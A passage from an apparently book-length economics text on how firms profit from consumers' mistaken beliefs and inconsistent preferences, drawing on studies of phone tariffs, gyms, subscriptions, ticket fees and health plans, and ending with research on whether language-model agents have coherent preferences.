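The table shows what customers pay. The first column of bills comes from competing companies whose customers judge their use correctly, and the other two come from companies with overconfident customers.

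| Minutes used | Correct beliefs, competition | Overconfident, competition | Overconfident, monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $55 | $25 | $180 |
| 400 | $70 | $25 | $180 |
| 700 | $85 | $160 | $315 |
| Average bill | $70 | $70 | $225 |

The calls are worth an average of $180 a month, so a monopolist takes $45 more from overconfident customers than the service is worth to them. Competing companies collect the same average bill as they would from customers with correct beliefs, because they cut the monthly fee to $25 to win business. Their overconfident customers get an unpleasant surprise one month in three, but they aren't poorer on average. Grubb warns that if customers have other preferences, overconfidence can hurt customers of competing companies or help those of a monopolist.

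Grubb tested the explanation on 2,332 phone accounts of students at an American university. They stayed within their allowance about 80% of the time, and in those months they used only half of it on average. In *Cellular Service Demand*, a later study of data from the same source, students on three-part tariffs went over their allowance 16% of the time. This pattern fits Grubb's theory, which predicts that customers will often pay for far too many minutes and sometimes for too few.

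The customers could also be sensible people who choose a plan before they know how much they will need, and a company might use three-part tariffs to separate those with different expectations. Grubb shows that this explanation conflicts with how customers on large and small plans used their phones. But the students in the data had little experience with what was then a new product, so they may have misjudged their use more than other customers would.

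### When competition returns the profit

The hotels and the competing phone companies both returned what they earned from mistakes by cutting the price that customers noticed. The phone customers all made the same mistake, so on average each got her own money back. At the hotels, naive guests overpaid by $10 each, and that money went to sophisticated guests through the lower price, but they spent half of it on avoiding the extras.

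A firm can't give the money back this way if the visible price is already as low as it can go. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017) studied this case in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, for hidden charges that customers can't avoid. Suppose a financial product costs a firm $10 to provide, has a visible price of zero and carries a hidden charge of $30. The firm makes $20 on each customer. Rivals can't undercut the visible price because it can't go below zero, and lowering the hidden charge doesn't attract customers who don't know about it.

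A firm could reveal the hidden charges, its own and everyone else's. Suppose that the product is worth $16 to customers. Once they understood the full price, they would pay up to $16, and the firm could serve the whole market at a profit of $6 a customer. If the firm has a share s of the market, it will keep quiet only if

s × $20 ≥ $6

With three equal firms, each earns $6.67 per customer in the market by hiding the charges, so none of them reveals them. Adding a fourth firm ends the deception, because each would then earn only $5 by hiding the charges, and one of them can earn more by revealing them. The firms then have to compete on the full price, which falls to $10.

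Now suppose the product is worth only $8. No informed customer would pay enough to cover its cost, so a firm that revealed the charges would lose its customers and gain nothing. The charges therefore stay hidden even if a hundred firms compete. As a result, a product worth less than it costs can stay profitable in a market with so many firms that a good product could not.

A better alternative can have the same effect. If informed customers would all switch to it, a firm gains nothing by informing them. Sophisticated customers buy the better product anyway, so they put no pressure on the sellers of the worse one. Heidhues and colleagues apply this to American mutual funds. Active funds pay managers to pick shares, while passive funds copy a market index for a much lower annual fee. Investors notice the fee for joining a fund more than the annual fee. The joining fee can't fall below zero,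 because the law forbids favoring new investors at the expense of existing ones. The number of active funds grew from 426 in 1975 to 7,223 in 2012, although passive funds were available for most of that time.

If active funds were the better product, a small active fund could do well by explaining annual fees to investors and charging slightly less. Heidhues and colleagues take the lack of such campaigns as evidence that active funds are worse. That inference depends on their model being right, and some economists argue that most active managers can beat the market. Vanguard, a large seller of passive funds, teaches investors about fees, but competition keeps its profit per investor low, so it has little reason to spend heavily on teaching them. In 1999 it managed $442 billion and budgeted $8 million for advertising.

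The price floor can exist without a law. A card company that paid people to sign up, for example, would attract many who took the money and kept using another card. Where the floor leaves firms with a profit on each sale, they may spend it on advertising and sales commissions, so their owners end up no richer even though customers still overpay.

### Sorting customers by naivete

Firms can sort customers without knowing anything about them. Fund companies, for example, offer two products, and naive investors choose the worse one. A firm may also have information about a person, such as past purchases, that suggests whether they are naive. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) studies firms that use such information to decide what to offer each person.

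If the hotels knew exactly which guests were naive, the naive guests would be better off. Hotels would compete for them separately, and the room price for a known naive guest would fall to $80. With $20 of extras she would pay $100, $10 less than before. A known sophisticated guest would lose her subsidy and also pay $100, for a room with extras cheap enough to be worth buying. Nobody would go to any trouble to avoid the extras, so that waste would disappear. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* shows more generally that if only sales to sophisticated customers are wasteful, perfect sorting is best for customers and firms taken together. Imperfect sorting often makes them worse off.

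Sorting naive customers from the rest can do harm when the waste affects everyone. Lenders who can't tell borrowers apart lend somewhat too much to all of them, because the naive ones will pay unexpected interest on the excess. Suppose half the borrowers are naive and each person borrows $100 too much. If lenders learn who is naive, they might lend those people $200 too much and the others the right amount. The total excess is the same, but if harm grows with the square of the excess, total harm doubles, because half as many people are each harmed four times as much.

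How much firms profit from naive customers also depends on which firms can identify them. In a model by Johnen (2015), each firm learns from experience which of its own customers are naive, but its rivals don't. A rival that cuts its visible price to win customers can't aim the offer at the profitable naive ones, so firms compete less. Requiring firms to share this information would leave customers better off.

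### Misprediction without circular preferences

All of these firms can profit from customers who make mistakes but don't have circular preferences. Grubb's phone customer is certain she will want 400 minutes, and she chooses the best plan given that belief. Her choice is coherent but her belief is wrong, and the company profits because it knows more about how people use their phones. The naive hotel guest leaves the extras out of her calculation. Under the test that separates incoherence from error, both cases are errors, because someone who knew only the customer's preferences and beliefs could not be sure of a profit.

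In the credit model of Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), a borrower is harmed only if her preferences are inconsistent over time and she fails to foresee it. She prefers to repay early when she signs the contract but prefers to repay late a month afterwards, and she pays heavily for the change. A sophisticated borrower, who has the same present bias but foresees it, gets the best possible loan. When lenders compete, so does a borrower who mispredicts her preferences but has no present bias.

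## When does competition protect an inconsistent chooser?

Hardly anyone runs money pumps outside a laboratory, though it should be an easy way to make a living if many people are inconsistent. One reason is that people can ignore a stranger's offers, as *Why Bounded Rationality?* (Conlisk, 1996) pointed out. They can't ignore every seller when they shop or borrow, but competition between sellers may protect them then.

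Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes how competition can prevent money pumps even if people are inconsistent. Laibson presents this as a reason to doubt some economists' inference from the lack of money pumps that few people have preferences a dealer could pump.

*The Relevance of Quasi Rationality in Competitive Markets*, a 1985 article by Thomas Russell and Richard Thaler, begins with a poem about a boy who thinks more coins are always better. He swaps a dollar for two quarters, the quarters for three dimes, the dimes for four nickels and the nickels for five pennies. He loses 95 cents because he meets only one trader at a time. If several traders had competed for his dollar, one would have offered three quarters, another four, and another ten dimes. The bidding would have stopped at 100 pennies, and the boy would have lost nothing despite his mistake.

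### Two dealers and a set of vouchers

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a similar result for people whose preferences change over time. Laibson's lecture illustrates it with an example that we can restate in dollars. Nora has store vouchers worth $300 for January, $200 for February and $100 for March, and each expires at the end of its month. In January, her utility from spending c₁, c₂ and c₃ in the three months is

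log c₁ + ½ log c₂ + ½ log c₃

In January she gives February and March equal weight, so she wants to spend the same in both. But in February her utility is log c₂ + ½ log c₃, and she wants to spend twice as much in February as in March. She is naive, so she doesn't foresee this change.

Suppose there is only one dealer, who can exchange vouchers for different months at face value. In January he offers to even out Nora's vouchers for February and March, and in February he offers to undo the swap, each time on the worst terms she will accept. If a second dealer can make the same exchanges, he can offer her slightly better terms and still make a profit. The first dealer then has to improve his offer, and the two keep outbidding each other until neither makes a profit.

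| | January | February | March | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's original vouchers | $300 | $200 | $100 | $600 |
| One dealer, after the first swap | $291 | $146 | $146 | $583 |
| One dealer, after the second swap | $291 | $184 | $92 | $567 |
| Competing dealers, after the first swap | $300 | $150 | $150 | $600 |
| Competing dealers, after the second swap | $300 | $200 | $100 | $600 |

A single dealer takes $33 from Nora and leaves her with less to spend in every month, whereas competing dealers take nothing and she ends up where she started. If Nora were sophisticated, even a single dealer could not pump money from her, because she would see no point in a swap she knew she would reverse.

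The general argument rests on prices. Suppose a dollar of spending in month t costs pₜ, and these prices are known and don't change. Every trade then exchanges things of equal value, so if Nora started with e₁, e₂ and e₃, whatever she ends up with must satisfy

p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃

If she had less for every month, the left side would be smaller than the right, so she can lose in every month only if she throws something away. Laibson and Yariv show that in a competitive equilibrium, nobody with *time-separable* preferences ends up with a smaller endowment by trading, whatever they believe about their own future behavior. Preferences are time-separable when the value of spending in one month doesn't depend on spending in another.

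So the rarity of money pumps is weak evidence that people are consistent. Nora's spending wouldn't reveal her inconsistency either. A formula in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) implies that someone who always gave the three months weights of 1, ⅔ and ⅓ would spend exactly as she does, at any prices.

### Worse off without being pumped

Competition keeps dealers from taking Nora's money, but she can still make trades she will regret. Suppose she starts with vouchers for $250, $200 and $150 instead. With competing dealers, she trades to $300, $150 and $150 in January, then to $300, $200 and $100 in February. She still has $600, and no dealer has profited. Yet by her preferences in each of the three months, she would have been better off keeping her original vouchers. Judged by her January preferences, the loss is equivalent to giving up about 1% of her spending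 every month.

Sophistication doesn't help here. If Nora foresees that she will raid her March vouchers anyway, she may as well spend more in January. To protect them, she would need a contract that stops her from trading in February. Laibson points out that such a contract works only if no third party will undo it, and competing dealers would be willing to. An irreversible contract is also risky because she might choose the wrong one.

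The freedom to leave has the opposite effect on a naive borrower. In the credit example from Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, lenders compete when she signs, but a month later she can only choose between her own lender's two repayment schedules. To put off paying $50, she has to pay $125 the month after. If another lender lent her the $50 at the market interest rate of zero, she would owe $50 instead of $125. Her original lender would then lose money on the contract and stop offering it. Competition therefore protects a customer from a mistake about what she will want later only if it continues after she signs, though a customer who knows her weakness may want to be locked in.

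### Trading costs and changing prices

Nora's round trip was harmless because the dealers worked for nothing. Suppose each swap costs a dealer $5 to arrange, and competition holds his fee to that amount. Nora will pay $5 in January and $5 in February, leaving her with her original vouchers and $10 less. This is a money pump even though no dealer makes a profit, because her $10 pays for arranging two swaps that cancel out. A sophisticated Nora would refuse the first swap. In an earlier version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that with transaction costs, money-losing trades of this kind are plausible only if people mispredict their own behavior.

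Prices may also change between trades. Selden and Wei show that if everyone is naive, prices in the second period generally differ from what people expected in the first. Suppose everyone has Nora's preferences and original vouchers, and nobody can issue more. In January they all want more for March, so $1 of March vouchers costs $2 of February vouchers. In February they care less about March, and the price falls to $1. A trader who predicted this could sell $10 of March vouchers for $20 of February vouchers in January, then buy them back for $10 in February. The people he traded with would have the same March vouchers as before and $10 less for February.

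If enough traders foresaw the change, their trades would bring the two prices together and the opportunity would disappear. Laibson and Yariv avoid this problem by assuming that everyone forecasts prices correctly. A naive person is therefore safest when others in the market are not naive, or at least don't all make the same mistake at once.

Time-separability can fail too. Laibson and Yariv construct an exception, restated by Selden and Wei, in which a woman initially cares only about what she will have in the third period. For example, if she enters the second period with $75, she will spend $50 and keep $25 for the third, but if she enters it with $50, she will keep it all. She foresees this, so she throws away $25 and ends up with $50 instead of $25. Her case is contrived, but ordinary habits also break time-separability. How much a smoker wants a cigarette today, for instance, depends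 on how much he smoked last month. The theorem doesn't cover him, though that doesn't mean anyone can money-pump him.

The theorem is also about markets in equilibrium, where supply equals demand. Selden and Wei cite a 2013 result by Gabrieli and Ghosal that some economies of people with inconsistent preferences have no equilibrium.

### Speculators and small samples

Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, show that buyers who follow a simple rule can be exploited through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. When deciding whether to buy a lottery, these buyers look at one person who has already bought it, and buy if that person's experience was good.

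For example, a speculator could create 100 worthless tokens and sell them for $10 each. Each week the holders resell them for $1 more, until after ten resales a token costs $20 and nobody else wants one. The first ten groups of buyers have made $100 each, or $1,000 in total. The last group has lost $2,000, and the speculator has the other $1,000.

If speculators repeat the scheme with new tokens, ten out of eleven past buyers will have made money. The average buyer loses about 91 cents, but a newcomer who asks one past buyer has a 91% chance of finding someone who made money. If he asks ten, there is still a 39% chance that all of them made money. The losses are large enough to outweigh the frequent small gains, but so rare that a small sample usually misses them.

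Competition between speculators may not protect these buyers. If a rival's tokens collapsed at $15 instead of $20, ten-week-old success stories would be no easier to find, and buyers who only ask whether somebody made money would not notice the smaller loss. Laibson and Yariv's theorem also doesn't cover these buyers, because they misjudge future prices. Under the test that separates incoherence from error, this is an error, because the speculator profits from knowing the odds better than they do.

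### When the better offer doesn't look better

Laibson uses apples to show which mistakes competition can make harmless. Suppose someone believes that eating an apple will save his life, and would pay $10 million for one. He still pays the ordinary price, because any seller who asks for more will lose him to another. But if he believes that only one farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge him far more, because he doesn't want the cheaper apples from other farms.

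Well-informed buyers may not be able to protect an inconsistent chooser. Russell and Thaler show that rational traders remove the effects of other people's mistakes only under strict conditions, including the ability to sell short. Suppose many people pay $8 for a branded painkiller because they don't realize that a $3 generic is identical. An informed shopper can buy the generic, but she has no way to bet against the brand, so she saves $5 without lowering the brand's price. Limits on arbitrage kept traders from correcting Palm's share price, and those limits are much tighter for painkillers, which nobody lends out for short selling.

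Random confusion also weakens competition. In a model Laibson describes, each buyer misjudges every product by a random amount and picks the one that looks best. She will usually have overrated the product she picks, so its seller can charge more than the product costs to supply. If the errors follow a bell curve, this markup shrinks only slowly as more sellers enter. With 1,000 sellers it is still 48% of the markup with ten, and with a million it is 32%. Sellers who profit from the confusion have little reason to make their products easier to compare.

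Brown, Hossain and Morgan tested how much visible terms matter by running 76 online auctions of iPods, and Laibson reports their estimates. If bidders took full account of shipping fees, adding $1 to the fee would lower bids by $1 and the seller would gain nothing. When the fee appeared only at checkout, each extra dollar raised the seller's total revenue by $1.13. When it appeared at the top of the page, revenue still rose by $0.66. Bidders had plenty of other sellers, but many apparently didn't compare full prices even when they could see them. Showing the fee helped, but not enough to make competition work as it did for Nora.

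### Small mistakes

A dealer also has little reason to pursue someone who is only slightly inconsistent. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued in 1985 that people who depart slightly from their best choice lose very little. Suppose a shop buys lamps for $20 each and sells 100 − p of them at a price of p dollars. It earns the most, $1,600, at a price of $60. At $57 it earns $1,591, and at $54 it earns $1,564. Doubling the error quadruples the loss, but even a price 10% too low costs the shop only about 2% of its profit.

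The same mathematics limits what a dealer can take from Nora. If she counted later months at 90% of their value instead of 50%, and started with the vouchers she would end up choosing, a single dealer could make only about $1 from the round trip, compared with $33 before. If each swap cost $5 to arrange, he wouldn't bother. Transaction costs therefore protect slightly inconsistent people, although they create a loss for very inconsistent ones.

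A mistake can have a large effect on others even when the person who makes it loses little. At $54 the shop loses only 2% of its profit, but it sells 15% more lamps than it would at the best price. Akerlof and Yellen applied this reasoning to recessions. When demand falls across the economy, a firm that is slow to cut its prices loses little, so it has little reason to hurry. But if many firms are slow, output and employment can fall substantially, and workers who had no part in setting the prices bear much of the loss.

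## How large are consumers' losses, and what reduces them?

Consumers who misjudge a contract typically lose from a few dollars a month to several hundred dollars a year, and they keep losing money because they remain customers. The loss is easiest to measure when a company sells the same service in two ways and many people choose the more expensive one.

### Gym members who pay by the month

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs between 1997 and 2001. At two of the clubs, a member could pay $70 to $85 a month, buy a year for the price of ten months, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member canceled, while the annual one ended after a year unless the member signed up again.

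The main evidence comes from 866 gym members who chose the monthly contract and paid at least $70 a month themselves. In their first six months they averaged about 4.4 visits a month and paid $17 a visit, when a pass would have cost $10. Eighty percent would have saved money by paying per visit. Among those who joined early in the study, the average member spent $1,423 over the whole membership and would have saved $614 by using passes.

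Monthly members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.3 full months passed between their last visit and the end of their contract, which cost them $187, and a fifth of members took at least four months. Annual members also overpaid at first, paying about $15 a visit. But their contracts expired automatically, those who renewed went more often, and the average annual member lost nothing over the whole membership.

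DellaVigna and Malmendier considered nine explanations. A dislike of paying at each visit could explain choosing a flat fee, but not why monthly members, who paid extra for the right to leave at any time, were 17% more likely than annual members to be enrolled after 14 months. Forgetting explains the slow cancellations but not the overpayment in the first months. Pressure from sales staff could explain much of the behavior, but in one group whose health insurer had told them about a special price of $6 a visit, those who took the monthly contract still paid an average of $10.31 a visit.

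A sophisticated member might choose the flat fee to make herself go more often, in which case $614 overstates her loss, because with a pass she would have gone less. But she would cancel soon after she stopped going. In DellaVigna and Malmendier's calculations, a sophisticated person who counts later benefits at 80% of their value takes about five days to cancel, and even one who counts them at 50% takes less than 15. A naive person who counts them at 70% keeps expecting to cancel soon and takes about as long as the real members did.

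DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanations are that people overestimate either their future self-control or their future efficiency at getting things done. Both involve a mistaken forecast, but only the first also involves an inconsistency over time. In a small survey at a shopping mall, gym-goers expected to make 9.5 visits in the next month, while the members in the main study averaged 4.2. These were different people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

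### Subscriptions that nobody cancels

In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used payment card replacements to study which subscribers would leave if they had to decide. When a bank replaces a card, the customer usually has to give each subscription service the new details, so doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten services, using records from a large American card network. The share of the original subscribers who remained fell by 2 percentage points in an ordinary month and by 8 points a month around a card replacement.

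Spending on groceries and gas returned fully to its old level after people got a new card, so they had not generally abandoned the account. This makes it less likely that subscription payments stopped because the new card disrupted all of a person's spending, or because they paid for the subscription with another card. About 20% of accounts that stopped paying for at least two months resumed within the two years of data.

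Einav and colleagues then estimated how long people would have subscribed if nothing had kept them from canceling. In one model, subscribers cancel when the service is no longer worth its price, but only if they think about it. For the average service, an estimated 18% of subscribers do so in a given month. This inattention raises the seller's revenue from a given group of subscribers by 87% on average, with a range from 14% to 230%. In the other model, subscribers always consider whether to cancel but find canceling a nuisance, which raises revenue by 120% on average.

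The study doesn't give losses in dollars, but we can roughly calculate subscribers' extra payments from its estimates if we assume a price of $10 a month. Subscribers to the service with the largest effect stay for 14.2 months on average, but would stay for 3.9 if they were always attentive, so they pay an average of about $103 extra. For the service with the smallest effect, the extra payment is $34. The loss is smaller than the extra payment if subscribers still get something from the service. For example, someone who values a month of films at $8 and pays $10 loses $2.

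The data can't show which model is right. In *Discussion*, a set of slides about the study, Strulov-Shlain argues that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, but that the remedy depends on why they don't cancel. Making customers choose again will help if they have forgotten the subscription, but if they find paperwork tiresome, making them choose every month will annoy those who want to stay.

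Consumers may also foresee some of these losses and decide not to subscribe. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment at a European newspaper in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically. Their own study included only people who had subscribed, so they could not measure how many others had decided not to.

### Ticket fees at the last step

Hidden fees can also change what people buy. Before August 2015, the ticket resale site StubHub showed full prices from the start. It then ran an experiment on several million users, which Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analyze in *Price Salience and Product Choice*. Half continued to see full prices, while the other half did not see StubHub's fee, about 15% of the ticket price, until checkout.

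StubHub users who saw the fee only at checkout spent about 21% more on average. They were 14% more likely to buy anything, and those who bought spent 5% more, partly because they chose seats nearer the stage. Only part of the extra spending is a loss, because they got tickets, often better ones. Suppose a fan would pay at most $110 for a seat. He picks one listed at $100, discovers at checkout that it costs $115, and buys it anyway. The hidden fee raised his spending by $115 but left him only $5 worse off.

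The fee evidently surprised many users. Those who saw it late were 19% more likely to select a ticket, but 45% less likely to complete the purchase once they reached the last page. Enough of them still bought tickets to raise total sales. Others may have known about the fee but found it tedious to work out each seat's full price, since those who saw the fee late were 56% more likely to look at several listings. Fewer than a quarter went back from the checkout to look for something cheaper.

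In an earlier StubHub experiment, in 2012, the site showed full prices for 33 of 99 soccer games. Users were also less likely to buy tickets to those games, by about 12%, though that estimate is imprecise. Everyone looking at the same game saw prices in the same form, which avoids an objection to the later experiment, that hidden fees might only have made people buy sooner and left fewer tickets for the users who saw full prices.

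### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

An American health plan usually has a deductible, an amount the patient pays each year before the insurer starts to contribute. A plan with a lower deductible normally has higher premiums. Suppose an employee can pay an extra $600 in premiums to lower her deductible from $1,000 to $500. The lower deductible saves her at most $500, so she ends up $600 worse off if she stays well and $100 worse off if she falls seriously ill. Economists say that the plan with the $1,000 deductible *dominates* the other, because she is better off with it in every case.

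Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor studied 23,894 employees of an American firm that offered many dominated health plans, meaning plans that cost more than an available alternative however much care the employee needed. No attitude to risk or belief about one's health can justify choosing such a plan. *Choose to Lose* (2017) reported that most employees chose one, and that the excess spending came to 24% of the premiums of the plans chosen. Most employees didn't move to a cheaper plan the next year.

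Bhargava and colleagues tested other explanations by asking people to make hypothetical choices. Neither the length and complexity of the menu nor an informed wish to avoid a large deductible was the main reason for the mistake. They concluded that most of these employees did not understand how insurance works. If so, the employees misjudged what the plans would cost. An employee would be incoherent if she understood every plan, cared only about the money, and still chose a dominated one.

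Many other employers also offer dominated plans. Liu and Sydnor (2018), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, examined 331 American employers that offered plans with both high and low deductibles. They estimated that the high-deductible plan dominated the other at about half of these firms. Across all the firms, an employee could expect to save more than $500 a year by choosing the high-deductible plan. The comparison assumes that both plans give access to similar doctors. It also doesn't account for people who couldn't pay a $1,000 hospital bill in January and so prefer to spread the cost over the year.

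A plan like this can arise without anyone intending to exploit employees. Suppose workers who choose the low deductible need more care, and their plan costs $6,000 a person, while the high-deductible plan costs $5,000. If the employer contributes $4,500 per person to each plan, workers pay premiums of $1,500 and $500. The $1,000 difference can easily exceed the most a worker could save through the lower deductible. Liu and Sydnor found that employers contribute roughly equal sums to each plan, and suspect that few benefits departments have noticed the consequence.

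Whether anyone gains when employees stay in the low-deductible plan depends on why that plan costs more. If it costs more because it attracts sicker people, healthier coworkers in the high-deductible plan gain because they no longer share the cost of that care. Liu and Sydnor put this transfer at around $200 a year per person. But a high deductible may also make a plan cheaper by leading people to use less care. Employees who stay in the low-deductible plan then miss a saving that nobody else receives. The data can't separate the two causes.

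### Learning and forgetting

People learn best from losses they can see. Sumit Agarwal, John Driscoll, Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson examined four million monthly credit card statements in *Learning in the Credit Card Market* (2008). Customers with new accounts paid about $15 a month in fees for late payments, cash advances and spending above the credit limit. Monthly fees fell by 75% over an account's first three years. The estimate compares each account with itself, so the fall was not due to careless customers closing their accounts.

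A customer who paid a fee one month was about 40% less likely to pay one the next month. But this effect faded by at least 10% a month, which means half of it is gone in under seven months. A customer may therefore pay a late fee, watch the due date carefully for a while, then slip again.

A credit card fee appears as a separate charge soon after the mistake, but a gym member who stays home gets the same bill as one who goes every day. The monthly gym members showed little sign of learning. Their average price per visit rose from $17 in the first six months to almost $23 in the next six. It would have fallen if those who rarely went had quit quickly, leaving more frequent visitors.

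Experience did only a little to protect StubHub's buyers from a fee that appeared at checkout. Showing the fee that late still raised spending by 15% among users who had visited the site at least ten times. After the experiment, StubHub showed everyone the fee only at checkout. Blake and colleagues then compared buyers who had already encountered the checkout fee with buyers seeing it for the first time, and found no difference in their spending over the next three months. Knowing that a fee is coming may not protect buyers if comparing full prices still takes effort.

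### Alerts and limits on fees

If people notice a loss too late, a company could warn them before it happens. US phone companies agreed with the telecommunications regulator that, by April 2013, they would alert customers who exceeded their allowances. Michael Grubb and Matthew Osborne used students' phone bills to estimate the alerts' likely effect in *Cellular Service Demand* (2015). The students underestimated how much they would call and how much their calls would vary, which cost them an average of $42 a year at existing prices.

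Grubb and Osborne predicted that alerts would leave the average customer $33 a year worse off, because competing phone companies would raise their monthly fees to make up for the income they lost when customers avoided expensive extra minutes. This is a forecast from a model, and it depends on how companies set their prices.

The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 did not have this effect. It restricted late fees and required banks to get a customer's consent before charging for spending above the credit limit. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet, Mahoney and Stroebel, 2015) measured the law's effects using data on 160 million accounts, comparing consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover.

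The limits reduced the cost of borrowing by 1.6% of the average balance a year, or $16 on a debt of $1,000. For people with low credit scores, the saving was more than $53 on the same debt. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks made up for this by charging more interest or lending less, and they put the total saving at $11.9 billion a year. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two types of card would have followed the same trend without the law.

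One possible reason for the different results is that banks had been keeping much of their fee income as profit instead of using it to lower other prices. A limit on fees would then reduce profit, and banks would have less need to raise other prices. The CARD Act's disclosure rule had much less effect. It required statements to show how much interest a customer would save by repaying the debt in three years instead of making only the minimum payment. Slightly more people paid the three-year amount, but total repayments did not detectably change.

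### Rules on canceling and hidden charges

In October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that required companies to make canceling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect. The court held that the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits that the law requires for rules with large economic effects.

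The FTC could still use a 2010 law that requires online sellers to explain automatic renewal clearly, get the customer's consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. It had sued Amazon under this law, alleging that the company enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made canceling difficult. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The total included a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each. Amazon also had to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

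An easy way to cancel helps only people who remember they have the subscription. The FTC proposed annual reminders for some subscriptions but left them out of its final rule. Einav and colleagues estimate that making people choose again every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue if people stay subscribed through inattention, and 48% if they stay because canceling is a nuisance. They assume that prices and the number of new subscribers stay the same, so the real effect could be smaller. The gyms' annual contracts worked similarly, since members had to sign up again to stay.

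Since May 2025, an FTC rule on hidden charges has required sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to include mandatory fees in the prices they advertise. If buyers respond as they did in the StubHub experiment, showing the fee from the start will reduce spending by about 17%. But sellers may adjust their prices, and the rule doesn't cover optional extras such as the phone calls in the hotel example.

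### Do losing consumers leave the market?

Unlike a bankrupt firm, a person who quits a gym or subscription can sign up for something else. The gym and credit card studies give the best evidence of limited, repeated losses because they follow the same customers for months or years. Credit card users' fees fell 75% from $15 a month as they learned, but they still paid nearly $4. In the health plan study, most employees kept their costly choice for another year. The subscription and ticket studies show that firms can earn more from the same customers for a long time, though neither measures how much worse off those customers are.

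A limited loss can still matter to a household with little money. At the firm Bhargava and colleagues studied, low-income employees were more likely to choose dominated plans. Liu and Sydnor also cite a 2013 study by Benjamin Handel, in which families of three or more earning less than $41,000 a year often chose health plans that were certain to cost them at least $1,000 extra a year, or at least 2.4% of their income.

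## What has happened to AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate?

AI agents have sold goods below cost, bargained badly for their users and, in simulations, paid dishonest sellers. These losses came mostly from misplaced trust, false beliefs and weak bargaining, and nobody has traced any of them to circular preferences. But the language models that run these agents do contradict themselves in tests.

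### How coherent are language models?

Economists first tested language models the way they test people. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), by Yiting Chen and colleagues, tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT on budget problems about risk, delayed payments, food and sharing money. The researchers scored its choices with several measures, including the money pump index. GPT was more consistent than the human subjects, but its consistency fell when they described the same kind of problem differently.

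In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested choices beyond budgets. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. Random picks would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all trios of outcomes, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%.

They also fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. If outcome x has an average utility of μₓ and a variance of σₓ², the probability that the model picks x over y is

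P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, for example, the model should pick x 84% of the time. The function fitted larger models better. These models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

Size did not make the models' choices more consistent over time. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and more money later closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, and that such curves described larger models better than smaller ones. Suppose an agent values a sum n months away at 1/(1 + 0.1n) of its face value. It will take $1,000 today rather than $1,080 in a month, which it values at $982. But when both payments are a year further off, it values them at $455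 and $470, so it plans to wait for the larger one. If it applies the same curve when the time comes, it will reverse that plan.

### The effect of wording and order

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's answers that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Critics objected that the study had forced the models to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with a five-point scale that included "no preference", and GPT-4o gave that answer for every pair. On a four-point scale without that option, a ranking of countries reappeared.

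This suggests that a ranking obtained under one format may not predict choices under another. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o is incoherent, since an agent that is indifferent between two options can pick either without contradicting itself. The order of survey options also mattered, and listing them from "not at all important" to "very important" instead of the reverse often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in human surveys.

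The order in which options are shown can also make a model's preferences look cyclic. A model that always picks the first option will appear to prefer apples to bread, bread to cheese, and cheese to apples if it sees each pair in that order. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, which makes such a model look indifferent. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model values, but in a real market a seller may decide which option the agent sees first.

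In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) measured cycles without removing the effect of the order in which options appeared. They had each of 20 models work on the tasks it chose, so that its choices had some consequence. More capable models had fewer cycles when choosing which questions to answer, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Excluding six models that strongly favored one position weakened the correlation only slightly, to −0.60. But when models chose between professional tasks, the correlation without strongly biased models was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. More capable models may therefore appear more coherent partly because they have less position bias.

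Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a more demanding test and found that larger models did not clearly do better. They took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. A hypothetical set might run from saving one coral reef to saving seven. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model that picks three reefs over a new museum should pick four reefs over it at least as often. If the model prefers four reefs to three, three reefs to the museum, and the museum to four reefs, a dealer could charge it for a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start.

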